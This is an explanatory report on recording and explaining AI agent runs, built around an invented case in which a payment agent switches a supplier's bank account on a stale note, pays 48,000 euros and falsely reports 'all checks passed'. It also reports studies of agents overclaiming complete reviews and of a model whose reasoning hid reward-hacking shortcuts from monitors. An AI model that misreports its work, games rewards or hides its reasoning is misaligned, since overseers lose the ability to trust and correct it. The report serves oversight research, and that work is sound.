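### When the vendor withholds the reasoning text

Some model vendors release only a summary of the text a model writes while reasoning, or none of it. FINOS notes that a company using such a model cannot fully meet Tier 3, however much it spends on logging, and should document that limit. The run record should state whether it contains the full reasoning text, a summary or neither. Otherwise a reader may mistake a summary for the original text.

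Tier 2 partly compensates by asking the model to write its reasons before each tool call. This is better than asking afterwards, when the model has already seen the result. But if the model does hidden reasoning first, the logged reasons are written separately and may leave out what influenced the call.

For the supplier run, missing reasoning text would matter fairly little for detecting the fault, because the dates alone reveal it and show that the change of account was unjustified. The text would matter more for finding the cause, since it might have shown whether the agent overlooked the note's date or noticed it and went ahead anyway, although reasoning text is not always faithful. A company that wants to investigate such questions should negotiate access to the reasoning text before it chooses a vendor.

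### Using the record to assign responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that the record should show who was responsible for harm as well as what happened. They argue that checking components separately cannot establish responsibility, because harm can arise from a combination of parts that each passed its own review. In the supplier run, for example, the memory software worked as designed when it returned the note it had stored, and so did the payment tool when it paid the account in the register.

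Their proposal begins with the causal contribution of each party p to a harm ω in a run τ:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

The first term is the probability of the harm in the run as it happened. The second is its probability if p's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised, with everything else unchanged as far as possible. Suppose we estimate from replays that the agent changes the account 90% of the time with the vague note, but only 10% of the time if the memory software also supplies the note's subject. The memory vendor's contribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a simple block in the register would have prevented every such change, the contribution of the register's maintainer is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

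These add up to 1.7 because either fix alone would have prevented most of the harm, so they cannot be used directly as shares of the blame. Hu and colleagues make responsibility proportional to κ and count only parties who could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or monitoring. If both parties in the example could have foreseen the harm and no responsibility remains for institutions, the two parties' shares are about 47% and 53%.

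Such percentages are less exact than they look. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly, and foreseeability is a matter of human judgment. Still, the proposal suggests two useful additions to the run record that don't require estimating probabilities: a list of who supplies and maintains each component, and evidence of what each of them knew about the component's limits.

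The researchers also built a test system that converts logs from different agents into steps with the same seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. A language model helps design the converter once, from training examples, and ordinary code then converts the logs. Monitors read each run as it happens and estimate the risk that it will fail within a fixed number of steps.

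The trained monitors predicted failure much better than chance or an untrained language model on four sets of tasks, covering web browsing, customer service, the use of add-on skills and command-line work. One version sorts partial runs into a few states that a person can read. In the web tasks, the estimated risk was 0.518 for a state of repeated clicking and 0.038 for a search that fitted the task.

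These results support the claim that a structured log can give early warning of failure, but they do not show that it can identify who is responsible. Hu and colleagues attribute a misdirected search to the developer of the search skill, who they say failed to limit retrieval, but the monitor found only that such searches often precede failure. The cause could instead have been a bad choice by the model or poor search on the website itself. Hu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and they did not test whether stopping a run after a warning prevents harm.

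The monitors also learned from runs that failed at their task. The supplier run would probably count as a success, since the agent cleared the invoice as instructed. A monitor could learn to catch such cases only if somebody had first reviewed the records of apparently successful runs and labelled the ones that broke a rule.

Hu and colleagues argue that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than the cost of detailed records does. They are responding to the objection that such records are expensive and favour large companies. Storage is cheap, but connecting every tool, memory and approval system to one log is likely to cost more. A small company that buys these systems from five vendors may also have little power to make those vendors cooperate.

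## How to turn the record into an explanation

A complete record of the supplier run would let an auditor find the fault, but few other readers would work through it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. A person or program has to turn such a log into a usable account. The four main ways to do this are useful for answering different questions.

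| Method | Question it answers | Likely result for the supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | What made this action more likely? | The note "call-back done" |
| The agent's own text | What did the agent write about its intentions and results? | "All checks passed" |
| A model's summary of the record | Roughly what happened? | The agent matched the invoice, updated the bank details and paid |
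| A structured report | Which requirements did the agent treat as met, and on what evidence? | No call-back for this change |

The first three results could all match the record without revealing that nobody phoned the supplier.

### Scoring what influenced an action

Attribution methods can score an agent's tools much as they score the inputs of a credit model. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, runs an agent on the same prompt with different subsets S of its n tools. The value v(S) is the similarity between the answer with those tools and the answer with all of them. A tool's score is its average contribution over every order in which one could add the tools:

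φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every subset S that leaves out tool i. Eight tools have 256 subsets, and sampling cuts the work to about 130 runs. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05.

The supplier company would need simulated tools for this. As Horovicz acknowledges, the scores also don't reflect the order of the calls, so they would not show that the agent changed the register just before it paid.

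A method closer to the company's question comes from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, who score the earlier messages, memories and tool results in a run. They reveal the run to the model one piece at a time, and after each piece they measure how probable the model finds the action a that the agent eventually took:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the i-th piece and gᵢ is its score. Suppose the model gives the change of bank details a probability of 10% just before it retrieves the call-back note and 80% just after. The note's score is then ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1. To find which sentences mattered within a high-scoring piece, the method removes each sentence in turn and also tries each one alone.

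In one example, a customer asks about a late parcel and gets a refund she never requested. The method traces the refund to a stored memory that past refunds had earned high ratings. Across eight constructed runs with Llama-3.1-70B, in 94% of cases the top-scoring sentence was one that all five human annotators had picked. This figure measures agreement with what people expected to matter, which may differ from what influenced the agent. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a company may be unable to get if it rents the model from a vendor.

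In the supplier run, the note would score just as high if it had recorded a valid call-back for this particular change. Attribution can therefore identify the agent's reason, but it doesn't show whether that reason was good.

### Attribution in a classifier and in fifty agent runs

Before turning to agents, Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution on two conventional models that separated advertisements for IT jobs from other job advertisements. They measured whether words kept their ranking by importance when the input changed slightly, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. Attribution was fairly stable for the simple classifier, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

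For the agent test, o4-mini worked on 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. GPT-5 then read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of fault. The researchers trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and used SHAP to score each flag's influence on the predictions.

| Fault flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs | Mean SHAP score |
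|---|---|---|---|
| Actions did not fit the user's goal | 63% | 42% | 0.47 |
| Inconsistent tracking of state | 53% | 19% | 0.42 |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 32% | 45% | 0.42 |
| Poor choice of tool | 26% | 29% | 0.12 |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68% | 68% | 0.12 |
| Departure from the plan | 21% | 13% | 0.09 |

Inconsistent state tracking means that the agent's understanding of the case stopped matching what its tools had returned. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

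SHAP gave a plausible overall ranking of the faults but could not locate the fault in any particular run. Each flag covers a whole run, so SHAP can only point to one of six flags, and an engineer must still search the log for the step. The scores also average absolute values, so they don't show whether a flag pushed the prediction toward success or failure. Incorrect tool use ranks almost as high as state tracking, even though it was more common in successful runs. Agents that attempt more complicated calls may make more small, recoverable mistakes.

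The published rates match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but another table in the paper gives 22 failures and 28 successes. If state tracking had no connection with failure, a gap this large between the two rates would arise by chance about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and the study tested six flags, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. The models date from 2025, so the rates probably don't describe current agents. On a second benchmark of 33 web tasks, only two runs succeeded, which is too few for a comparison.

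Chaduvula and colleagues also acknowledge that these links are correlations. A difficult task could both confuse an agent and make it fail, in which case better state tracking might help less than one would expect from the figures.

### What agents write about their own work

An agent's reasoning text may be unfaithful, but it can still be used as a list of claims to check. People who delegate work usually read the agent's final report instead, and researchers have compared many of these reports with the logs.

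In the coding sessions, the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. That figure is not alarming by itself, since any useful summary leaves out most of the log. It is more worrying that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. "All checks passed" in the supplier run has the same fault, because it gives a result without the action that would establish it.

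Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims from agents' reports by hand and found support in the log for 36%, while an automated checker accepted 67%. The comparison shows how lenient the checker was, but 36% is not an estimate for agents' reports in general, because they chose the sample to cover each of the checker's verdicts.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read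 every file.

### Building a structured report

A company can avoid relying on the agent's account by giving the log to another model and asking what happened. Vineis and colleagues compared this approach with a method that builds a structured report before writing any prose.

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations.
2. A language model splits the goal into separate requirements that somebody could check independently.
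3. For each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as met, and what evidence the log contains for each. Every proposal must point to a specific entry in the log.
4. Ordinary code rejects proposals that point to a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry. An optional check also tests whether the cited text really implies the requirement.
5. Code compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and labels every requirement.
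6. A language model writes an explanation of each step and a short overall summary, using only what is in the report.

The evidence at the third step can be internal (written by the agent) or external (returned by a tool or the environment). Together with the agent's behaviour, this distinction gives eight combinations.

| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
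|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The agent's behaviour matches the evidence in the first four labels but not in the other four. The three "missed" labels apply to agents that had the evidence but did not act on it.

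### The call-back requirement

The supplier run raises a problem at the second step. Vineis and colleagues derived all the requirements in their experiments from the user's goal before analysing the run, but the goal here, "clear the overdue invoices", does not mention call-backs. Their method also allows new requirements to enter during the run, so the software could add "a call-back confirmed this change" when the agent reads the policy at step 5. Loading the company's payment rules into the list beforehand would be safer, because otherwise the report on an agent that never opened the policy would contain no call-back requirement.

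Once the requirement is on the list, the report follows it through the run.

| After step | Next action | Acts as if a call confirmed the change? | Evidence of that call | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: reads the rule | Searches its memory | No | None | Genuine gap |
| 6: finds the note of 9 March | Changes the account | Yes | None | Ungrounded |
| 7: changes the account | Pays 48,000 euros | Yes | None | Ungrounded |
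| 8: pays | Reports "all checks passed" | Yes | None | Ungrounded |

The prose for step 6 might then read, "The agent found a note of an earlier call-back, then changed the account as if a call had confirmed the new account. The record contains no such call." A reader learns where the run went wrong, and an auditor can follow the pointers to the note and the email.

The "self grounded" label leaves a gap in this protection. Suppose the agent had falsely written before step 7, "The call-back for this change is complete." That sentence would count as internal evidence, so the label would change from "ungrounded" to "self grounded", which the method treats as agreement, and the warning would disappear. For consequential actions, a company should therefore require external evidence and count the agent's notes from earlier runs as internal. It should also turn on the optional check at the fourth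 step, since without it a pointer to the March note might be enough.

### How well the structured report worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 run records from agents that answered questions with the help of tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of these records, covering 12 questions, a human annotator built a reference report directly from the log. The fidelity score is the share of requirements, counted at every step, that a generated report got right:

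fidelity = requirements matched / requirements in the human report.

The structured method scored 0.82. A model that received the same log and had to fill in the same report in a single attempt scored 0.06, and 74% of its reports scored zero. One wrong pointer made a requirement count as an error, so 0.06 does not mean that 94% of the model's statements were false. The structured method scored lower, at 0.64, on a set of logs that mostly recorded the agent's reasoning and did not show its external tool calls.

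The model produced no usable direct prose summary for 18% of the logs in 20 attempts, partly because long logs exceeded the input limit of the service the researchers used. Human evaluators found 73% of the summaries they saw reasonably complete, but gave 46% the lowest rating for faithfulness to the run.

An automated judge missed most of this. Of the 23 direct summaries that both the judge and humans rated for overall quality, the judge approved 83% and humans approved 22%. Humans approved 31% of all 26 summaries. The judge rejected only three of the 18 summaries that humans rejected. The lenient checker in the coding study made the same kind of error, so a company should compare a model's judgments with people's before accepting its approval of an explanation.

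The judge did much better when it was given the structured report alongside each explanation, catching 14 of the 16 explanations that humans considered unfaithful to the run. This suggests that structured reports could make automated review more useful, provided they are accurate. When the researchers wrote explanations from the poor reports that direct prompting had produced, which misrepresented the run, humans found 90% of the explanations faithful to those reports but approved only 55% overall.

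It is unclear how far these results extend to payments or medical work. The agents only answered questions, the human sample was small, and a lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, generated every report and explanation. A stronger model would probably write better direct summaries, which could narrow the gap.

The method can also explain only what is in the log. If the clerk had phoned the supplier and not recorded the call, the report would still label the requirement "ungrounded", which would be wrong about what happened even though it fits the log.

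### Missing evidence and causes

An "ungrounded" label shows that support was missing but doesn't explain why the agent acted anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log is not enough to distinguish a cause from a coincidence. Showing that the note caused the change of account would therefore require replays from step 6 with an altered note. The same objection applies to any causal reading of Chaduvula and colleagues' flags, and to one of Vineis and colleagues' labels.

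*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates such tests. It has the agent redo its decision at a step many times and measures how much the distribution of final outcomes shifts. Its validation so far relies on synthetic cases with known causes.

A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restarted each one several times. The restarted copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed rarely, and in 20 when tools failed more often. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. Investigators should therefore compare an unaltered replay with the original run before drawing conclusions from an altered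 one.

The company doesn't need a replay to call the change of account unjustified, but it does need one before telling anyone that the note's vague wording caused the change.

### The minimal explanation packet

A reader who receives only the prose has no way to tell a careful explanation from a fluent guess. Chaduvula and colleagues propose always delivering an explanation as a "minimal explanation packet" with three parts:

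- **Account:** the explanation itself, in a form that a person can read.
- **Evidence:** the log entries, documents and tool results behind it, with enough context to interpret them.
- **Verification signals:** the results of checks on the explanation or the run, such as flagged faults or whether a replay gave the same result.

For the supplier run, the account would explain that the agent changed the bank details without a call-back. The evidence would include the policy, the email, the March note and the register entry before and after the change. The verification signals would include the "ungrounded" label and the results of any replays the company had run.

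A packet can have all three parts and still contain a bad explanation. An example would be a direct summary with a few log entries attached and a lenient judge's approval. The verification signals are most useful when they come from a check that the explanation could have failed, so each packet should include the name of the check and how often it catches known mistakes. Chaduvula and colleagues used the parts of the packet to organise their analysis but did not test whether packets help readers.

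### Explaining the same run to different readers

An explanation usually answers a question about why one thing happened instead of another, such as why the money went to one account and not another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on research in philosophy and psychology that treats explaining as a conversation, in which the recipient decides whether the explanation is good enough. The supplier, the finance manager and the auditor want different comparisons explained, so a single text is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

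Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, suggests letting users choose when they see explanations and whether they cover what the agent did, how uncertain it is, or how it coordinated with others. This seems sensible for extra detail, but making the explanation of the central fault optional would be risky, because a supplier who does not know about the missing call has no reason to ask about it.

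*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives some guidance on layout. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants found the standard log long and repetitive, and missed small errors with large effects. For example, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

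The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the most errors with the summary organised around the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These results support building explanations around requirements, as Vineis and colleagues do.

In the final study, a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so the estimates are rough, but it suggests that a clear layout does not ensure careful reading. It therefore seems best to state the fault in the opening lines rather than rely on readers to find it. *HANSEL* (2026)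 adds that users can verify an agent's summary only by going back to what the agent did, so each important claim should link to the relevant entry in the record, shown as the agent saw it.

The supplier's owner wants to know where the money went and how to get it. The company should send this explanation to the contact details it already had before the email arrived, because the email may have come from a thief.

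> We paid your invoice for 48,000 euros into an account ending in 8092, instead of the account ending in 4417 that we had used until then. Our automated payment system changed the account because of an email dated 2 November that appeared to come from you. Our rules required us to phone you first to confirm the change, but nobody did. If the account ending in 8092 is not yours, please phone our accounts team today on the number in your contract. A member of staff will review the payment with you and tell you what we are doing to correct it.

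This text leaves out the agent's memory and the stored note, which would not help the owner get paid, but it includes the company's mistake.

The finance manager has to limit the damage, so her version starts with the money at risk and separates what the company knows from what it still has to find out.

> **The agent paid a Halden Packaging invoice by sending 48,000 euros to a bank account that nobody had verified.** It had replaced the supplier's account details after an email of 2 November, relying on a call-back note of 9 March that concerned the old account. It then wrongly reported "all checks passed". We do not yet know whether the email was genuine. The immediate steps are to phone Halden on the number we held before 2 November, block further payments to the new account, and ask the bank whether it can hold or recall this payment. We should then look for other changes of bank details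 where the call-back note is older than the request.

The last instruction matters because the same agent may have accepted old notes for other suppliers. Searching the structured reports from other runs for "ungrounded" call-backs could show how many.

An auditor needs to be able to reject the company's conclusion, so the auditor's version of the explanation consists mainly of claims and the record entries that support or contradict them.

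| Claim to test | Entry in the record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice was payable | Step 2: invoice and purchase order match | Supported |
| A call-back rule applied | Step 5: policy for changes above 10,000 euros | Supported |
| A call-back confirmed this change | Step 6: note of 9 March, about the account ending in 4417 | Ungrounded |
| The new account was in the register when the agent paid | Steps 7 and 8: the agent entered it, then paid | True, but not independent confirmation |
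| All checks passed | Step 9: the agent's final report | Contradicted by the missing call-back |

The auditor's packet should also contain the full log, the version of the policy in force in November and the method that produced the labels. The auditor would still not know whether somebody made a call that was not logged, or whether the wording of the note misled the agent.

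## How to check that an explanation is true

Suppose the company explains step 7 of the supplier run by saying, "The agent changed the bank details because it had found a note of a call-back." The record contains that note, and the agent read it just before the change. The explanation could still be false, because the agent might have changed the details even without a note. It could also be true but leave a clerk believing that the agent verifies call-backs, when it actually accepts old ones.

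These problems need separate checks. A record check compares the explanation with the run record. A cause check tests whether the explanation identifies what caused the action, which is faithfulness in the full sense. A reader check tests whether the explanation's recipient can use it. The pass marks below are suggestions.

| Check | Procedure | Pass mark | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | List the important facts from the log, then compare them with the explanation | Every claim has a supporting entry, and no fact about permission is missing | The log may be incomplete, and an account that fits it may name the wrong cause |
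| Cause | Change one fact, rerun the agent from that step and compare its actions with a written prediction | The action changes with the fact the explanation names, and not with facts it implies are irrelevant | Another cause may take over, or the edit may alert the agent |
| Reader | Ask people to predict the agent's next action, with and without the explanation | The explanation removes at least a quarter of their errors and makes no type of case worse | People may predict well from a false explanation |

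### Checking against the record

The person doing the record check should read the log before the explanation, because a fluent explanation tends to draw attention to the entries it mentions. The annotator for Vineis and colleagues likewise worked from the log alone. One person can still misread a log, so for consequential actions it seems worth having two people write the list separately.

A reviewer has to check both that the explanation's claims are true and that it includes the facts on the reviewer's list. The explanation that the agent paid a matching, overdue invoice within its limit is 100% accurate. But it covers only three of the six facts if the list also includes the call-back rule, the missing call and the agent's own edit to the register.

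Automated judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. In Vineis and colleagues' sample, human evaluators found 25 explanations incomplete, and the automated judge flagged only nine of them. A company that automates the record check should therefore have software search for a fixed list of required facts, such as the date of the call-back, instead of asking a model whether the explanation seems complete.

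### What reasoning text leaves out

The easiest evidence to collect about why an agent acted is the reasoning its model wrote beforehand. Researchers have mostly tested this evidence on multiple-choice questions, a simpler setting than an agent's run. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A or a tag in the question's metadata. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, so its written reasoning should mention the hint.

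In the best-known study, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes that study and applies its method to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

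Some newer models acknowledge hints much more often, but the exact rates are uncertain. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time when it was somebody's suggested answer, and 35.5% of the time for the least acknowledged type.

A company also loses much of the evidence if its vendor withholds the reasoning text. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the visible answers did. Young thinks that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are usually shorter, and a keyword count cannot distinguish an admission from a passing mention.

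Agents may also fail to mention inputs that look legitimate. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A stored note saying "call-back done" looks helpful, so an agent might rely on it without mentioning it. None of these studies tested agents on long runs with tools, so their percentages may not hold for payments.

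### What happens when training penalises the text

Training can make reasoning text less revealing without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The training run was small and did not feed into any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

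During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. But solutions that resembled shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose these figures all describe the same shortcuts, and that there were 100 at the start, with about 11 unmentioned. By the end there would be 126, with about 46 unmentioned, about four times as many as at the start. Anyone who monitored only the vocabulary would have thought the problem had more than halved.

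In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, but it is only one small comparison. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Penalising only the final output may not be safe either. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in toy environments, when a model was penalised for mentioning a certain form of cheating in its output, it also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Suppose the supplier company trains its agent on clerks' ratings, and the clerks give low marks to reports that mention a missing call-back. The agent might then stop mentioning missing call-backs, even in its reasoning, and still not ask for the call-backs. The company should therefore keep its checks on explanations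 separate from anything it uses to train the agent.

The problem may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Whether reasoning text counts as an explanation

Some researchers conclude from results like these that reasoning text should not count as an explanation. It can omit what drove the answer, yet it reads so much like an honest account that people may trust it. It may also come after the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments on models' internal activations in which models settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning as if still working it out.

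Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint tests treat incomplete accounts as false. Any short text about a huge computation has to leave things out. They applied other tests to reasoning texts that had failed the hint test. In one test, they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the answer had depended on the reasoning text. More than 20% of the texts passed in many settings, and up to 60% passed in one setting.

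They also sampled many reasoning texts for the same question. When a hint was attributed to a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual patterns, the extra samples hardly raised this chance.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

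1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

An auditor has the one text that the agent wrote before it acted, and is in the position of someone with a single sample.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support for reasoning text. The paper tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The result also held when reasoning text replaced the explanations written for users.

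If a lender's explanation leaves out the factor that decided a loan application, the applicant cannot contest the refusal. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the text false, but calling the explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful does not help much when somebody is owed reasons.

It seems best to treat reasoning text as evidence about a run, and to give more weight to what the agent admits than to what it leaves out. If the agent wrote "this note is from March, but I will go ahead", that would be strong evidence that it had noticed the date, but the lack of any such comment would not show that it had overlooked the date. In Zaman and Srivastava's summary, even critics such as Barez and colleagues (2025) value reasoning text for communication and for spotting unwanted behaviour, but want further verification before anyone relies on it.

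### Changing one fact and running the agent again

In an intervention test, the investigator changes one stored fact in a replay of the kind described earlier and checks whether the agent's action changes as the explanation predicts. For the call-back note, the test could go as follows.

1. Write down what the explanation predicts. If the agent changed the account because of the note, it should usually stop when the note is missing.
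2. Restore the run to the point just before the agent retrieves the note, and replay it unaltered to confirm that the copy behaves like the original.
3. Replay it 50 times with the original note, to see how often the agent changes the account by chance.
4. Replay it 50 times with the note removed.
5. Replay it 50 times with a clearer note: "Call-back done on 9 March for the account ending in 4417."
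6. Replay it 50 times with a change that should not matter, such as a different invoice number.

Removing the note tests something different from clarifying it. The table shows the number of replays in which the agent changed the account, for three invented sets of results.

| Original note | No note | Clearer note | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | The agent relied on the note, and the vague wording mattered |
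| 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 44 of 50 | The agent relied on there being a note, whatever it was about |
| 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 43 of 50 | The agent would have changed the account anyway |

These cases need different fixes, but the record check cannot distinguish them because the log of the original run is the same in all three. Clearer notes would fix the problem in the top row but do almost nothing in the other two, where the company needs a rule that blocks the change. In the bottom row, the one-sentence explanation at the start of this section is false.

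Fifty replays of each version are enough to detect a drop from 90% to 10%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Even ten of each would probably reveal a drop that large. But if the clearer note reduced the rate only from 90% to 70%, the investigator would need about 62 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Step 6 is easy to skip, but it can show that a principle the model cites doesn't fully explain its choice. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. Under the stated principle, the swap should have made no difference, so the principle cannot have been the whole reason for the model's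 choice.

Intervention tests can also mislead. If the email had included the words "as confirmed by phone with your team", it might have persuaded the agent to change the account even without the note. An investigator who removed only the note would then wrongly conclude that it had played no part. Catching this error would take further replays that removed both the note and those words. An edit can also have unintended effects. A note that spells out the old account number might make the agent more careful in general, so it is worth trying several wordings.

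The results apply only to the model version used in the replay, and the saved state and tool outputs limit what an investigator can change. The four sets above also require 200 replays to check one sentence about one step, so most companies will reserve the test for serious incidents and for explanations they plan to reuse across many cases.

### Finding the step to test

An investigator with a long log first has to decide which step to test. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks that measure how well models can do this. One of these, TRAIL, contains agents' logs in which people have marked and classified the errors. Vineis and colleagues cite its finding that leading models of the time were unreliable at identifying such failures.

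Who&When, also from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In separate tests, the model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved it to locate the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the resulting accuracy at identifying the step "miserable", even for the best models.

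Better models alone have not solved the problem. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the original methods with three 2026 models. Given the whole log at once, the models found the exact step in only 14.7% to 17.9% of runs. Newer methods do better because they first trace which earlier results each step used. In June, *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reported 46.0% on runs from automatically generated teams and 29.1% on the harder runs from hand-built teams. By October, Deng and colleagues had reached 52.7% on the two sets combined.

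In an example from their paper, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent misread it and left out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The method traced the wrong answer back through the table and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

The table gives the range of scores across the three models that Deng and colleagues used.

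| Benchmark | Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Whole log at once | 68.3–71.7% | 89.3–91.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | DeFA | 76.3–80.3% | 92.7–95.3% |

The scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, but they are probably a weaker guide to performance on real incidents. Its creators insert one error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This makes the labels very reliable, but inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones, which would explain why even the simplest method finds about 70% of the inserted errors.

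On the original benchmark, the simplest method comes within three steps of the correct one almost as often as DeFA does. A human investigator may find a short passage nearly as useful as an exact step. The diagnoses can also help developers. When Deng and colleagues fed theirs into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system without them.

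It is unclear why this is so hard for models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether they lack the ability or fail to express information they already encode internally.

These benchmarks contain only failed runs. The supplier run appeared to succeed, so the methods, like the monitors described earlier, would help only after somebody noticed that it broke a rule. DeFA asks a model to judge whether correcting a step would have saved the run, without rerunning the agent. The model's answer is worth checking with an intervention test, but it cannot replace one.

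### Testing whether readers can use it

A reader who understands why an agent acted should be better at predicting what it will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this with people as well as models. Participants see a question and a model's answer, then predict the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. If their accuracy is lower with the explanation, it has misled them.

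Mayne and colleagues, who used models as the predictors, measure the benefit as the share of errors that the explanation removes:

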